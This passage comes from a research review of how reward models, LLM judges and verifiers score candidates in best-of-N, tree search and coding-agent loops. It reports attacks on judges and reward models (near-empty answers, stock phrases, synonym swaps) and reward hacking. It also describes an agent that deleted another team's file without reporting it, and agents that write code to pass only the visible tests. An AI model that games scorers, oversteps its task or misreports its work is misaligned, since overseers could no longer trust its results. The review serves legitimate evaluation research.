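On the Game of 24, the original search also declined at the large budget, from 84.3% to 82.9%, while ReSCALE rose from 83.4% to 85.3%.

In trees that led to wrong answers, the researchers found that the search had spent most of its visits on a few steps and neglected the alternatives. The imbalance grew with the budget, as in the example with branches A and B. The original search also favours the most-visited step when it commits to one, so an early favourite gets both more visits and a better chance of being chosen.

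ReSCALE keeps the same generator and value model but uses a procedure called Sequential Halving to divide the search's visits among candidate first steps. With eight candidates and 24 visits, it visits each candidate once and drops the worse half. It then visits the remaining four twice each, drops two more, and visits the last two four times each. Random "Gumbel" noise varies which candidates are included. In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE reached 60.1%. Removing Sequential Halving lowered that score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

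With only two branches and 1,000 visits, Sequential Halving would give each branch 500 visits before choosing. This would prevent the search from neglecting A, but if B still scored 0.8 after 500 visits, the search would choose B anyway. Sequential Halving can therefore help only where further visits change the scores. There is also little evidence of continued improvement, since ReSCALE gained only half a point on GSM8K between the medium and large budgets. The experiment does show that part of the damage came from how the search divided its visits, because the value model was the same in both versions.

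Best-of-32 with the same value model reached 53.4% on GSM8K, using about 3,500 tokens. There was no best-of-N run at the larger budgets, so it is unclear how much of ReSCALE's lead comes from tree search and how much from the extra computation.

### Small errors and the option to go back

Errors can add up even when a search doesn't lose a path completely. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a generator writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the user wants only strings without c, each equally likely. The value model is exact except that it slightly overrates every valid string ending in a. The sampler picks each letter in proportion to the generator's probability times the value.

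If the value model overrates such strings by 10%, the sampler picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Every finished string is still valid, but the long ones contain too many a's. The small error in each choice accumulates with length. The total variation distance from the correct distribution, where 1 means no overlap, rises from about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters to 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

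In a second example, the value model's score lags by one step, so it correctly reflects the previous step but doesn't depend on the newest one. These scores can't guide a sampler that only moves forward, because each score arrives after the choice it concerns, but a sampler that can delete its last step could use them.

At each move, the VGB algorithm either adds a step to the text or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a step is the generator's probability of that step times the value of the longer text, and the weight for deleting is the value of the current text. An inflated value for a partial text makes the sampler enter it more often but also back out of it more often, and the two effects cancel. For a finished text, only the final reward counts.

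Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the final reward is exact and every intermediate value is within a fixed factor of its true value, VGB's finished texts follow the correct distribution as closely as the user likes. Intermediate errors then make the search slower, possibly much slower, but not less accurate. The bound on the number of moves needed for a finished text grows with the fourth power of the error factor and roughly with the cube of the text's length, or with the square in a refined version.

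The experiments with VGB are small. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct spread of test lengths more closely than the forward-only sampler and did about equally well on two other measures. It also wrote more coherent sentences when it had to avoid the letter "e". VGB generally needed more computation, and the experiments didn't test whether it solves more reasoning problems.

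### Does search correct its own mistakes?

A defender of tree search could reply that early scores are provisional. If a branch's later scores are low, its average falls and the search moves to other branches, so a bad first estimate should do little lasting damage.

The reply fails for beam search, which never returns to a path it has dropped. For Monte Carlo tree search, whether it works depends on where the later scores come from. Suppose every visit to branch A or B ends with a finished solution and a reliable check of the answer. B's average soon drops from 0.8 towards 0.3, and about 985 of 1,000 visits go to A. If the scorer instead overrates B's finished solutions as much as its unfinished ones, B's average stays at 0.8 and A gets only about 30 visits with the same algorithm and budget. Go programs are in the first situation, because the rules determine who has won a finished game.

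Many language-model systems fall in between, using the same learned model to score both partial and finished solutions. Even then, finishing a solution can add information, because the model's input then includes where the path leads. In their first paper, Yu, Li and Wang completed each partial solution once and replaced its score with the same value model's score for the finished solution. The search then kept a valid path more often in all four settings, by 1.7 to 6.0 points. Cinquin and colleagues found that their version of Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree searches.

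Those scores correct errors caused by seeing too little of the solution, but not a bias that remains once the solution is complete. If a model gives high scores to long, careful-looking answers whether or not they are right, each completed solution of that kind adds another high score to the average, and the search will treat 500 repetitions of one error as strong evidence. Rohatgi and colleagues' theory has the same limit. Without an exact final reward, VGB isn't guaranteed to reach the correct distribution, although it still prevents errors from growing out of control as length increases.

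Wei and colleagues' survey fits this pattern. Reported gains from Monte Carlo tree search are routinely 10–40% over a single answer in mathematics and programming, where numerical checks or unit tests can show whether a finished attempt is correct. In open-ended writing without such a check, search is usually only marginally better than strong ordinary decoding. Where scores are only weakly related to correctness, more search can make the results worse.

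## Robustness and consistency of the score

A score is robust if it stays the same when something irrelevant to quality changes, such as an answer's layout, and falls when something relevant gets worse, such as a step in the argument. It is consistent if the scorer gives the same result on repeated calls, even after someone rewords the instructions or reorders the answers being compared. A scorer that gives every answer 0.7 is consistent but not robust, because its score never falls. Developers can measure consistency without knowing which answers are right.

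Both properties matter for selection because the candidates for one question are often rewordings of each other. In the baker's problem, candidates C and D use the same reasoning, but one scored 0.81 and the other 0.74. Both answers are right, so the gap does no harm here. But if wording alone can change a score by 0.07, it can also rank a wrong answer above a right one.

### A calibrated score that one phrase can fool

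Suppose a verifier scores half of all candidates for a question 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and these scores match how often the candidates are correct. One candidate in 10,000 contains the phrase "checked by two methods", and the verifier scores all such candidates 0.99. The phrase is unrelated to correctness, and only half of these candidates are right. This error adds only about 0.00005 to the expected calibration error (ECE), and a developer who labels 1,000 candidates has a 90% chance of never seeing the phrase. Best-of-16 is still right about 90% of the time.

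Then someone tells the generator to check its work by two methods, and the phrase appears in half of the candidates without making them any better. The verifier hasn't changed, but the ECE rises to about 0.25, and best-of-16 accuracy falls to 50%, no better than a random draw. A scorer is calibrated relative to a particular population of candidates, so it can lose its calibration when that population changes. Robustness describes how the score responds to a change in the text, even if the changed text is rare today.

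### Judges that accept near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a real case of this kind. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and its only task was to decide whether the response matched the reference. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. By the end, 94% of them consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all responses.

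The team then gave ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Solution", to a range of judges on five sets of questions. All ten are wrong for every question. The table shows the share of these responses that each judge accepted and how well the judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

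| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added negative examples | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary agreement barely predicts the results in the other columns. Claude 4 Sonnet was right on 95% of a standard benchmark for judges, yet it accepted a blank space as a correct answer on 57.7% of the MATH questions.

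Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. Their evidence is that hiding the question cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so their hypothesis can't be the whole explanation.

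Banning a list of phrases would not solve the problem, because similar phrases can also fool the judge. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the phrases they already had, and found that GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K questions. To fix this, they cut 20,000 solutions down to the opening sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The fix also worked on phrases outside the training set, although the table suggests that ordinary fine-tuning as a judge had already removed most of the weakness.

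The direct danger for best-of-N is small, because a normal generator rarely produces a two-word response. The acceptances matter more as a sign that a judge can give a verdict without using the response, since such a judge would also accept a full-length wrong answer.

### Changing the wording but not the meaning

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested the first half of robustness, that irrelevant changes should not matter. The researchers applied 28 changes that should not affect the ranking to RewardBench, a widely used benchmark in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. Some changes are artificial, such as ten quotation marks around each text, while others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and translation into Spanish and back. The researchers changed both answers in each pair and counted how often the model still scored the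 better answer higher.

All ten leading reward models in the test lost accuracy, in many cases to below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the original result came from recognising the format. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one that scored best on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who picks the top model may therefore be picking the one that best fits the benchmark's peculiarities.

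Some of the changes are adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program, which a generator is unlikely to do by accident. But natural changes also caused large drops. Paraphrasing alone led to a drop of 5 to 12 percentage points for a reward model that the team trained itself.

They then trained a second version with an extra penalty proportional to the squared difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The table gives both versions' accuracy, averaged over all the changes that apply.

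| RewardBench subset | Standard: original | Standard: changed | With penalty: original | With penalty: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowers accuracy on the original pairs and raises it on the changed ones, except on the safety subset, where both fall. The gap between the two shrinks there only because accuracy on the original pairs is lower to begin with, so robustness should be reported alongside accuracy. On the reasoning subset, the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing didn't shrink, while the drop from other changes went from 21.9 to 16.6 points.

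In tests that included best-of-64 sampling, answers obtained with the second version beat those obtained with the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was the Llama model that had written the training paraphrases, so some of the advantage may come from a shared preference for certain wording.

Testing a fixed list of changes finds average weaknesses, while *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for the worst case. Its main attack computes which words in each answer affect the score most, has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, and repeats this until the reward model prefers the worse answer. A simpler attack adds a stock sentence. In one example, the reward model correctly preferred August 2, 1776 as the date on which the Declaration of Independence was signed. It switched to July 4 after the researchers added a warning to the correct answer that the response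 might be misleading, and a line to the wrong answer calling the response helpful and safe. The warning is arguably a relevant change, since a reader might reasonably trust an answer less because of it, but the praise should not affect the score.

Testing the second half of robustness requires answers with a real defect that the scorer could overlook. *HARVE* (2026) introduces 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a version that looks similar but cites invented authorities, leaves out a required step, drops a necessary caveat or answers a related but different question. Two practising attorneys wrote or revised the legal questions and their good answers. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses the same 300 pairs to test both halves. It lengthens the better answer without changing its content, to see whether length alone raises the score,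 and compares the result with polished but off-topic text.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Perturbation tests show that a benchmark can overstate a reward model's quality, but developers still need some way to choose a reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a better-designed benchmark helps. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

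One of the benchmark's six parts contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on this part if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A large spread would mean that the model gives equally good answers very different scores, and best-of-N would select answers based on those differences.

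The researchers then used 113 reward models to select among 16 candidates per question on seven other benchmarks. The average accuracy of the answers a reward model selected correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) had found a similar relationship for programming and mathematics. The RewardBench 2 score was much less useful for choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning. Among 17 models, those scoring from 50% to 68% gave similar results, and high-scoring ones often failed to help when they came from a different model family than the generator.

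*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's tastes, seems to contradict the best-of-N result, but it appears to have compared only six models. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N, and two other personalised test sets reached 0.09. All its reported coefficients are multiples of 1/35, as they would be with six models. With so few models, a true correlation of 0.8 could easily show up as 0.26.

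The correlation of 0.87 is good evidence for choosing among very different reward models at an N of about 16, but weaker evidence for choosing between two good ones, because a quarter of the variation remains unexplained. It also provides little evidence about rare flaws. RewardBench 2 contains roughly 7,500 answers, so a flaw triggered by a phrase that occurs in one answer in 10,000 has about an even chance of going untested. The phrase would appear among the 16 sampled answers on fewer than 0.2% of questions, so the check against actual selection would miss the flaw too.

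### Why agreement is not correctness

A common way to handle an unreliable judge is to ask it several times, or ask several judges, and take the majority answer. This works if the mistakes are independent. If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right on 90% of yes-or-no questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges fall short of this. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges make equally variable errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of one judge. The panel is then worth

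k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli found φ = 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would almost never make a unanimous mistake. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct labels. People disagreed moderately or strongly on two-thirds of the items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. However, the panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench pairs.

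Kohli also reports that the best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset. But the best judge varied by dataset, and a developer without labels doesn't know which one it is. The panel was still 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge, which was right on 67.5% of the items.

Iyengar's data show the same dependence, since a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had independently accepted half of the wrong answers, close to the observed average, only about 15% would have been accepted by six or more.

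A majority vote can even lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. For a given question, this happens exactly when voting raises the ratio of false to true acceptances, the same ratio that determines the ceiling on repeated sampling. Precision doesn't fall if true acceptances grow by at least the same factor as false ones.

Suppose 40 of 100 candidates are correct and 60 are wrong. Of the wrong ones, 36 contain a plausible mistake that each call accepts with probability 0.8, and the other 24 are so obviously wrong that no call accepts them. A majority of nine calls accepts a plausible mistake 98% of the time, because voting amplifies the more likely verdict. The effect on precision depends on the correct answers. In case 1, every call accepts the same 36 correct answers and rejects the other four. In case 2, each call accepts each correct answer with probability 0.7.

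| | One call | Majority of nine | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 28.8 | 35.3 | 1.23 |
| Correct answers accepted, case 1 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 1.00 |
| Precision, case 1 | 55.6% | 50.5% | |
| Correct answers accepted, case 2 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 1.29 |
| Precision, case 2 | 49.3% | 50.5% | |

In case 1, there is no uncertainty about correct answers for the vote to remove, so voting only adds mistakes. In case 2, voting recovers enough correct answers to outweigh the mistakes it adds.

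Iyengar tested the condition by treating each call as a question to one of the eight judges, chosen at random. For a majority vote of nine calls on MATH-500, the condition held for the pooled data and for 61% of the individual problems. The accuracy of the final answer changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the eight additional calls per candidate did negligible harm but had no benefit.

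The condition failed on GPQA, and the vote raised precision on 86% of the questions. Final accuracy improved by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. A developer can determine which situation applies from a small labelled sample with several verdicts on each answer.

Repeated verdicts from one judge are even less independent than verdicts from several judges. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts on the near-empty answers. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the average acceptance rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of general questions but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. The experiment changed the prompt and the number of verdicts together, so their effects can't be separated.

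### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, and correlated errors limit its benefit in the same way. The earlier statistical model assumes that quality and scoring error are independent normal variables with equal variance, and that the system returns the best of 100 candidates. Averaging divides the variance of the error that is independent across reward models by the number of reward models, but it does not reduce the error they share. The table gives the average quality of the selected candidate, which would be 2.51 with a perfect scorer.

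| Reward models | All errors independent | Half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.04 |

When the reward models share half their error variance, the first five provide most of the possible gain, and even an unlimited number would leave the winner at 2.05. Shared errors limit the gain in this way only if they differ between candidates for the same question.

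*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) considers a generator trained or adjusted to maximise the average score of an ensemble of reward models. It proves that if the reward models have no shared bias, the true reward approaches the best achievable value as models are added, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number. If they share a bias, the generator converges on whatever the biased average favours.

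Reward models usually share errors, because developers tend to fine-tune them from the same base model on the same preference data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles of models that were also pretrained separately. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, and separate pretraining helped more. But neither eliminated reward hacking, because some flaws appeared in every member.

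Disagreement within the ensemble can reveal such flaws when a phrase fools only one member out of five, and taking the lowest score instead of the average would neutralise the phrase. If it fools all five, their scores agree, and neither the average nor the minimum removes the error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that different seeds, or even different models, don't guarantee different errors on the outputs that optimisation reaches. Members whose errors are weakly correlated on ordinary answers may therefore still share errors on the highest-scoring ones.

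Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another reward model. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) studies small verifiers that often miss arithmetic errors. The verifier writes a short program to recompute the calculations, the system discards candidates whose numbers don't match, and a reward model ranks the rest. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that generates many solutions outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one on MATH.

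The program and the reward model can miss different errors. In the baker's problem, recomputing 3 × 12 exposes the arithmetic error in candidate A, which a reward model might pass because the candidate's reasoning is sound. Candidate B adds the 20 rolls sold instead of subtracting them. Its arithmetic, 36 + 20 = 56, is correct, so only a scorer that checks the reasoning against the question can reject it.

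## Agents: when the score picks actions, feedback and stopping points

An outcome reward model's score can determine which of an agent's runs supplies the final answer, whether the agent tries again, what feedback it reads before the next attempt, and when the system gives up. Runs can also change files, databases and accounts, and returning a different run doesn't reverse those changes.

### One loop of a coding agent

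Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that prints the wrong due date on invoices. The system runs the agent in three separate copies of the code and scores each run. It submits the highest-scoring run if the score is at least 0.8. If the best score is between 0.3 and 0.8, it returns that run to the agent with feedback on what seems wrong. If the best score is below 0.3, or if three rounds pass without a submission, the system stops and hands the bug to a person.

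| What the score decides | A wrong fix scores too high | A correct fix scores too low |
|---|---|---|
| Which run to keep | The wrong fix displaces a correct one | A worse run takes its place |
| Whether to submit | The user gets a faulty program | The system spends another round on finished work |
| What feedback to give | The agent builds on the faulty fix | The agent may rewrite code that already worked |
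| When to stop | The system keeps working on a hopeless approach | The system gives up on a bug it has already fixed |

Retrying with feedback differs from drawing more candidates because later attempts depend on earlier verdicts. Suppose an attempt fixes a bug 30% of the time, and the scorer accepts 90% of correct fixes and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 bugs, the first round produces 27 correct submissions and 7 wrong ones. If the other 66 bugs get a fresh attempt with the same odds, the total after two rounds is about 45 correct and 12 wrong.

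Now suppose that feedback raises the agent's success rate in the second round to 40%. The agent also changes whatever the scorer marked down, even when it hasn't found the bug, so the scorer now accepts 30% of wrong fixes. The total becomes about 51 correct submissions and 19 wrong ones. The agent succeeds more often, but the share of submissions that are correct has fallen from 79% to 73%.

Inaccurate feedback can also make the agent less successful. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict a program's output, then gave a coding agent these predictions instead of the real output. The agent resolved 68.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with real output, 60.2% with predictions from a 72-billion-parameter model, and 55.2% with predictions from a 32-billion-parameter model. The predicting models also had access to the reference fix for each bug,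 which would not be available for a new bug. An agent that reads a scorer's critique faces a similar risk.

Some systems also pass the feedback to the scorer. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan et al., 2024) introduced LATS, which applies Monte Carlo tree search to an agent's actions. After a failed attempt, the language model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and both the agent and its value function receive it in later attempts. A mistaken reflection can therefore mislead both in the same direction.

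Reflections helped modestly in their tests. On HotPotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, removing the reflections lowered accuracy from 63% to 58%. The agent learned from the environment whether each answer was correct, so its reflections were at least based on accurate feedback. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the reflections were often too generic to help, and agents tended to get stuck.

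### Actions that cannot be undone

A search over text can return to any earlier step by giving the model the earlier text again. Zhou and colleagues built LATS on this property, and they list as a limitation the method's assumption that an agent can return to earlier states of its environment. In WebShop, a simulated store, LATS makes up to 30 attempts per instruction, and an attempt can end in a purchase. Resetting the simulation undoes these purchases, but a real store would ship the orders.

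Coding agents avoid part of the problem by working in a container, an isolated copy of the software and its files. The system can delete the container and start again. But deleting the container doesn't undo an email, a payment or a change to a shared system. Sun and colleagues describe agents' interactions with their environments as "often irreversible".

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A scorer could give this run a zero after the file was deleted, but that would not restore it.

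Best-of-N makes irreversible damage outside a run's container more likely, however good the scorer is, because the system returns only one run but the effects of every run remain. If each run has a 1% chance of causing such damage, 32 runs have a 27% chance of causing it at least once.

A system can instead score each proposed action and carry out only the best one. This keeps the rejected actions from affecting the environment, but the scorer has to judge each action without seeing its result. Zhou and colleagues score a step after the agent has seen its result, because the result makes the score more accurate. A system that can't undo actions doesn't have that information, so its scores are least reliable where mistakes do the most harm.

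### Selection and training need different things from a score

*SWE-RM*, published in December 2025 by Alibaba's Qwen team and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, examines whether a scorer that is good at selecting runs also works as a training reward. Their outcome reward model takes the whole trajectory and the final code change as input and computes a score from the logits for "yes" and "no". It has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The team collected more than 400,000 agent runs, kept about 100,000 and labelled each by whether it passed the task's tests.

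The reward model then chose among 32 runs for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Selection raised the share of tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for the generator Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

The benchmark is no longer a useful measure of how good coding agents are. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI reached this conclusion in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Comparisons between scorers on the same runs are still informative, although faulty tests distort them too.

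Before building the final model, the team compared the two early scorers mentioned earlier, A and B, which had similar selection gains (4.7 and 4.5 points). A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was about a third of B's. When the team used each scorer as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved steadily, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

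Selection depends only on which run scores highest, but training uses every run's score, so it is also harmed when the scorer misranks two mediocre runs or gives a correct run an unexpectedly low score, as B often did.

The experiment doesn't isolate calibration as the cause, because A and B also differed in discrimination and training data. Both were trained on 20,000 runs, but A's data had two correct runs for every wrong one and came from several generators and collections of tasks. B's data had one correct run for every four wrong ones, all from a single collection and from a generator outside the family it had to score.

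A calibrated score does not always give training an unbiased signal, although the paper also offers a theoretical argument that it does. The constant score in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated, but it gives every run the same reward, which gives training no basis for favouring one run over another.

Calibration isn't strictly necessary either. In the team's training method, the agent attempts each problem 16 times. Each attempt counts by how far its reward lies from the average of the 16, divided by their standard deviation:

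advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If the reward is the score alone, halving every score changes nothing, because it halves both the numerator and the denominator. A scorer that did this could have a terrible ECE and still train the agent equally well. Errors do harm when they change the relative gaps between attempts at the same problem, which ECE doesn't measure directly.

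A later training experiment supports the same conclusion as the comparison of A and B, with the same limitation. The team trained one agent with SWE-RM and another with a deliberately weaker scorer trained on only 5,000 runs. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent trained with SWE-RM solved 31.3% and the other solved 15.0%. The best reward combined SWE-RM with real test results. The agent trained with it solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when the reward used tests alone.

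### What made the scorer better

When scorers were trained on fewer than 5,000 runs, selection accuracy sometimes fell as the number of candidates grew. With more than 20,000 training runs, it generally rose. The team attributes the declines to unfamiliar trajectories, which are more likely to appear in a larger sample, and notes that one wrong run with a very high score is enough to cause a wrong selection. Selection accuracy improved little beyond 25,000 training runs, but calibration kept improving. The ECE fell from 0.481 with 500 training runs to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

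Agents' trajectories are long, and the scorer has to fit a whole trajectory into its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The table shows how the window's size affected selection among 32 runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of the tasks in a single run.

| Context window (tokens) | Trajectories that fit | Accuracy of selected run |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
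| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

A trajectory that is too long for the reward model to score can't be selected, even if its fix is correct. This acts like a falsely low score for long runs, which are common on difficult tasks. A calibration test that covers only scored trajectories would miss the problem.

The team's results also show that calibration and selection accuracy don't always improve together. They varied the ratio of correct to wrong runs in the training data while keeping the total fixed. These are the results for Qwen3-Coder-Max.

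| Correct : wrong in training data | AUC | ECE | Accuracy of best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1 : 2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1 : 4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1 : 8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The scorer with an ECE of 0.299 selected slightly better than the one with 0.121, and even the one with 0.541 did almost as well. The gap between 71.0% and 71.8% is only four tasks out of 500, so the table isn't evidence that poor calibration helps, but it does show that ECE can more than quadruple while selection stays about the same.

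This is probably because changing the ratio mostly shifts all the scores together. If wrong runs become 16 times as common relative to correct ones, as they do between the top and bottom rows, an ideal scorer's odds for any given run fall by a factor of 16. A run that scored 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, then scores 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The order of the runs doesn't change, so the same run still scores highest. Real training is less regular, since the ratio of 1 to 4 gave better calibration than 1 to 2.

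A rule that submits any run scoring at least 0.8 would behave very differently with these five scorers. In the invoice example, the rule might never submit anything with the scorer from the bottom row, even though that scorer would choose among finished runs nearly as well as the one from the top row.

Selection at this scale can also lower the solve rate. The team had four existing verifiers choose among the same 32 runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max. With three of them, the selected runs solved between 65.0% and 66.2% of the tasks, less than the 67.0% solved by a single run. One of the three, the SWE-Gym verifier, had an AUC of 0.752, close to SWE-RM's 0.768, but the runs it selected solved only 65.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.6% for SWE-RM. The SWE-Gym verifier's context window of 32,000 tokens may explain much of the difference.

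### Tests, learned scorers and their combination

Two of those four verifiers ran tests instead of using a learned scorer. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 26 runs per task from their 32-billion-parameter agent. Their test-based verifier first keeps the code changes that do best on the repository's existing tests. It then ranks these by how many they pass of the new tests that a second agent wrote to reproduce the bug. Their learned scorer is a 14-billion-parameter outcome reward model.

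| Selection method | Tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Single run | 34.4% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Outcome reward model | 42.8% |
| Outcome reward model and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Outcome reward model, existing tests and new tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect verifier (coverage) | 64.4% |

Each method on its own stopped improving at about 43%, but for different reasons. Tests often can't tell candidates apart. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and wrong changes. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and others had mistakes that made them fail even on the correct fix. On a small share of problems, up to 10% of the tests accepted a wrong change and rejected a correct one.

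The outcome reward model gives finer scores, but the agent's own account of its work can influence them. In one wrong run that the reward model accepted, the passages with the highest attention weights were the agent's statements that it had reproduced the issue, covered the edge cases and found that the fix worked. Attention weights don't prove that these statements raised the score. Training the reward model without certain inputs is a better test. Removing the agent's written thoughts lowered selection accuracy from 42.8% to 41.4%, and keeping only the final code change lowered it to 37.6%. Most of the useful information in the trajectory therefore seems to come from the actions and tool outputs, and little from the agent's claims.

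The combined method keeps only the runs that the outcome reward model ranks highest, then adds the number of passed tests to the model's score. Since that score lies between 0 and 1, it can break a tie but can't outweigh a single test. Removing the initial filter lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 49.8%, probably because the filter removes weak candidates that misleading tests could favor. Tests can also be a better use of computation than further attempts. Adding five coding runs to the original 16 raised accuracy from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the test-writing agent instead raised it to 49.3%.

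Sun and colleagues tried an intermediate approach, in which a model predicts test results without running the tests. The model writes a test report before giving a verdict, and the system averages three verdicts per candidate. With eight runs per task, selection raised accuracy from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same runs, selection with the R2E-Gym scorer reached 59.4%, and with the OpenHands critic 59.6%.

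The comparison is uneven because only the predicting model receives the benchmark's official tests and the reference fix. A developer with a new bug has neither, and a developer who has the tests could usually run them. The method is therefore useful mainly where running the code is impractical, for instance when generating training data from thousands of projects that are hard to install. Even with the tests and the reference fix, about 22% of the solutions the model accepted in a separate evaluation were wrong.

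Learned scorers for code also miss faults that the tests miss. SWE-RM's labels come from test results, so it learns to give high scores to runs that pass by exploiting a gap in the tests.

### Flaws that selection finds and flaws that agents aim at

In the earlier example of a flawed verifier, 1% of candidates exploited the flaw by chance. The generator had no information about the verifier and would have produced the same candidates with a different one, so a smaller N would have kept the exploit rare in the output.

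An agent can also choose its actions based on how the system will score them. For example, it might find the test files and write code that passes only those tests. Reducing N offers less protection here because even a single run may contain the exploit. Closing one loophole may also lead the agent to look for another.

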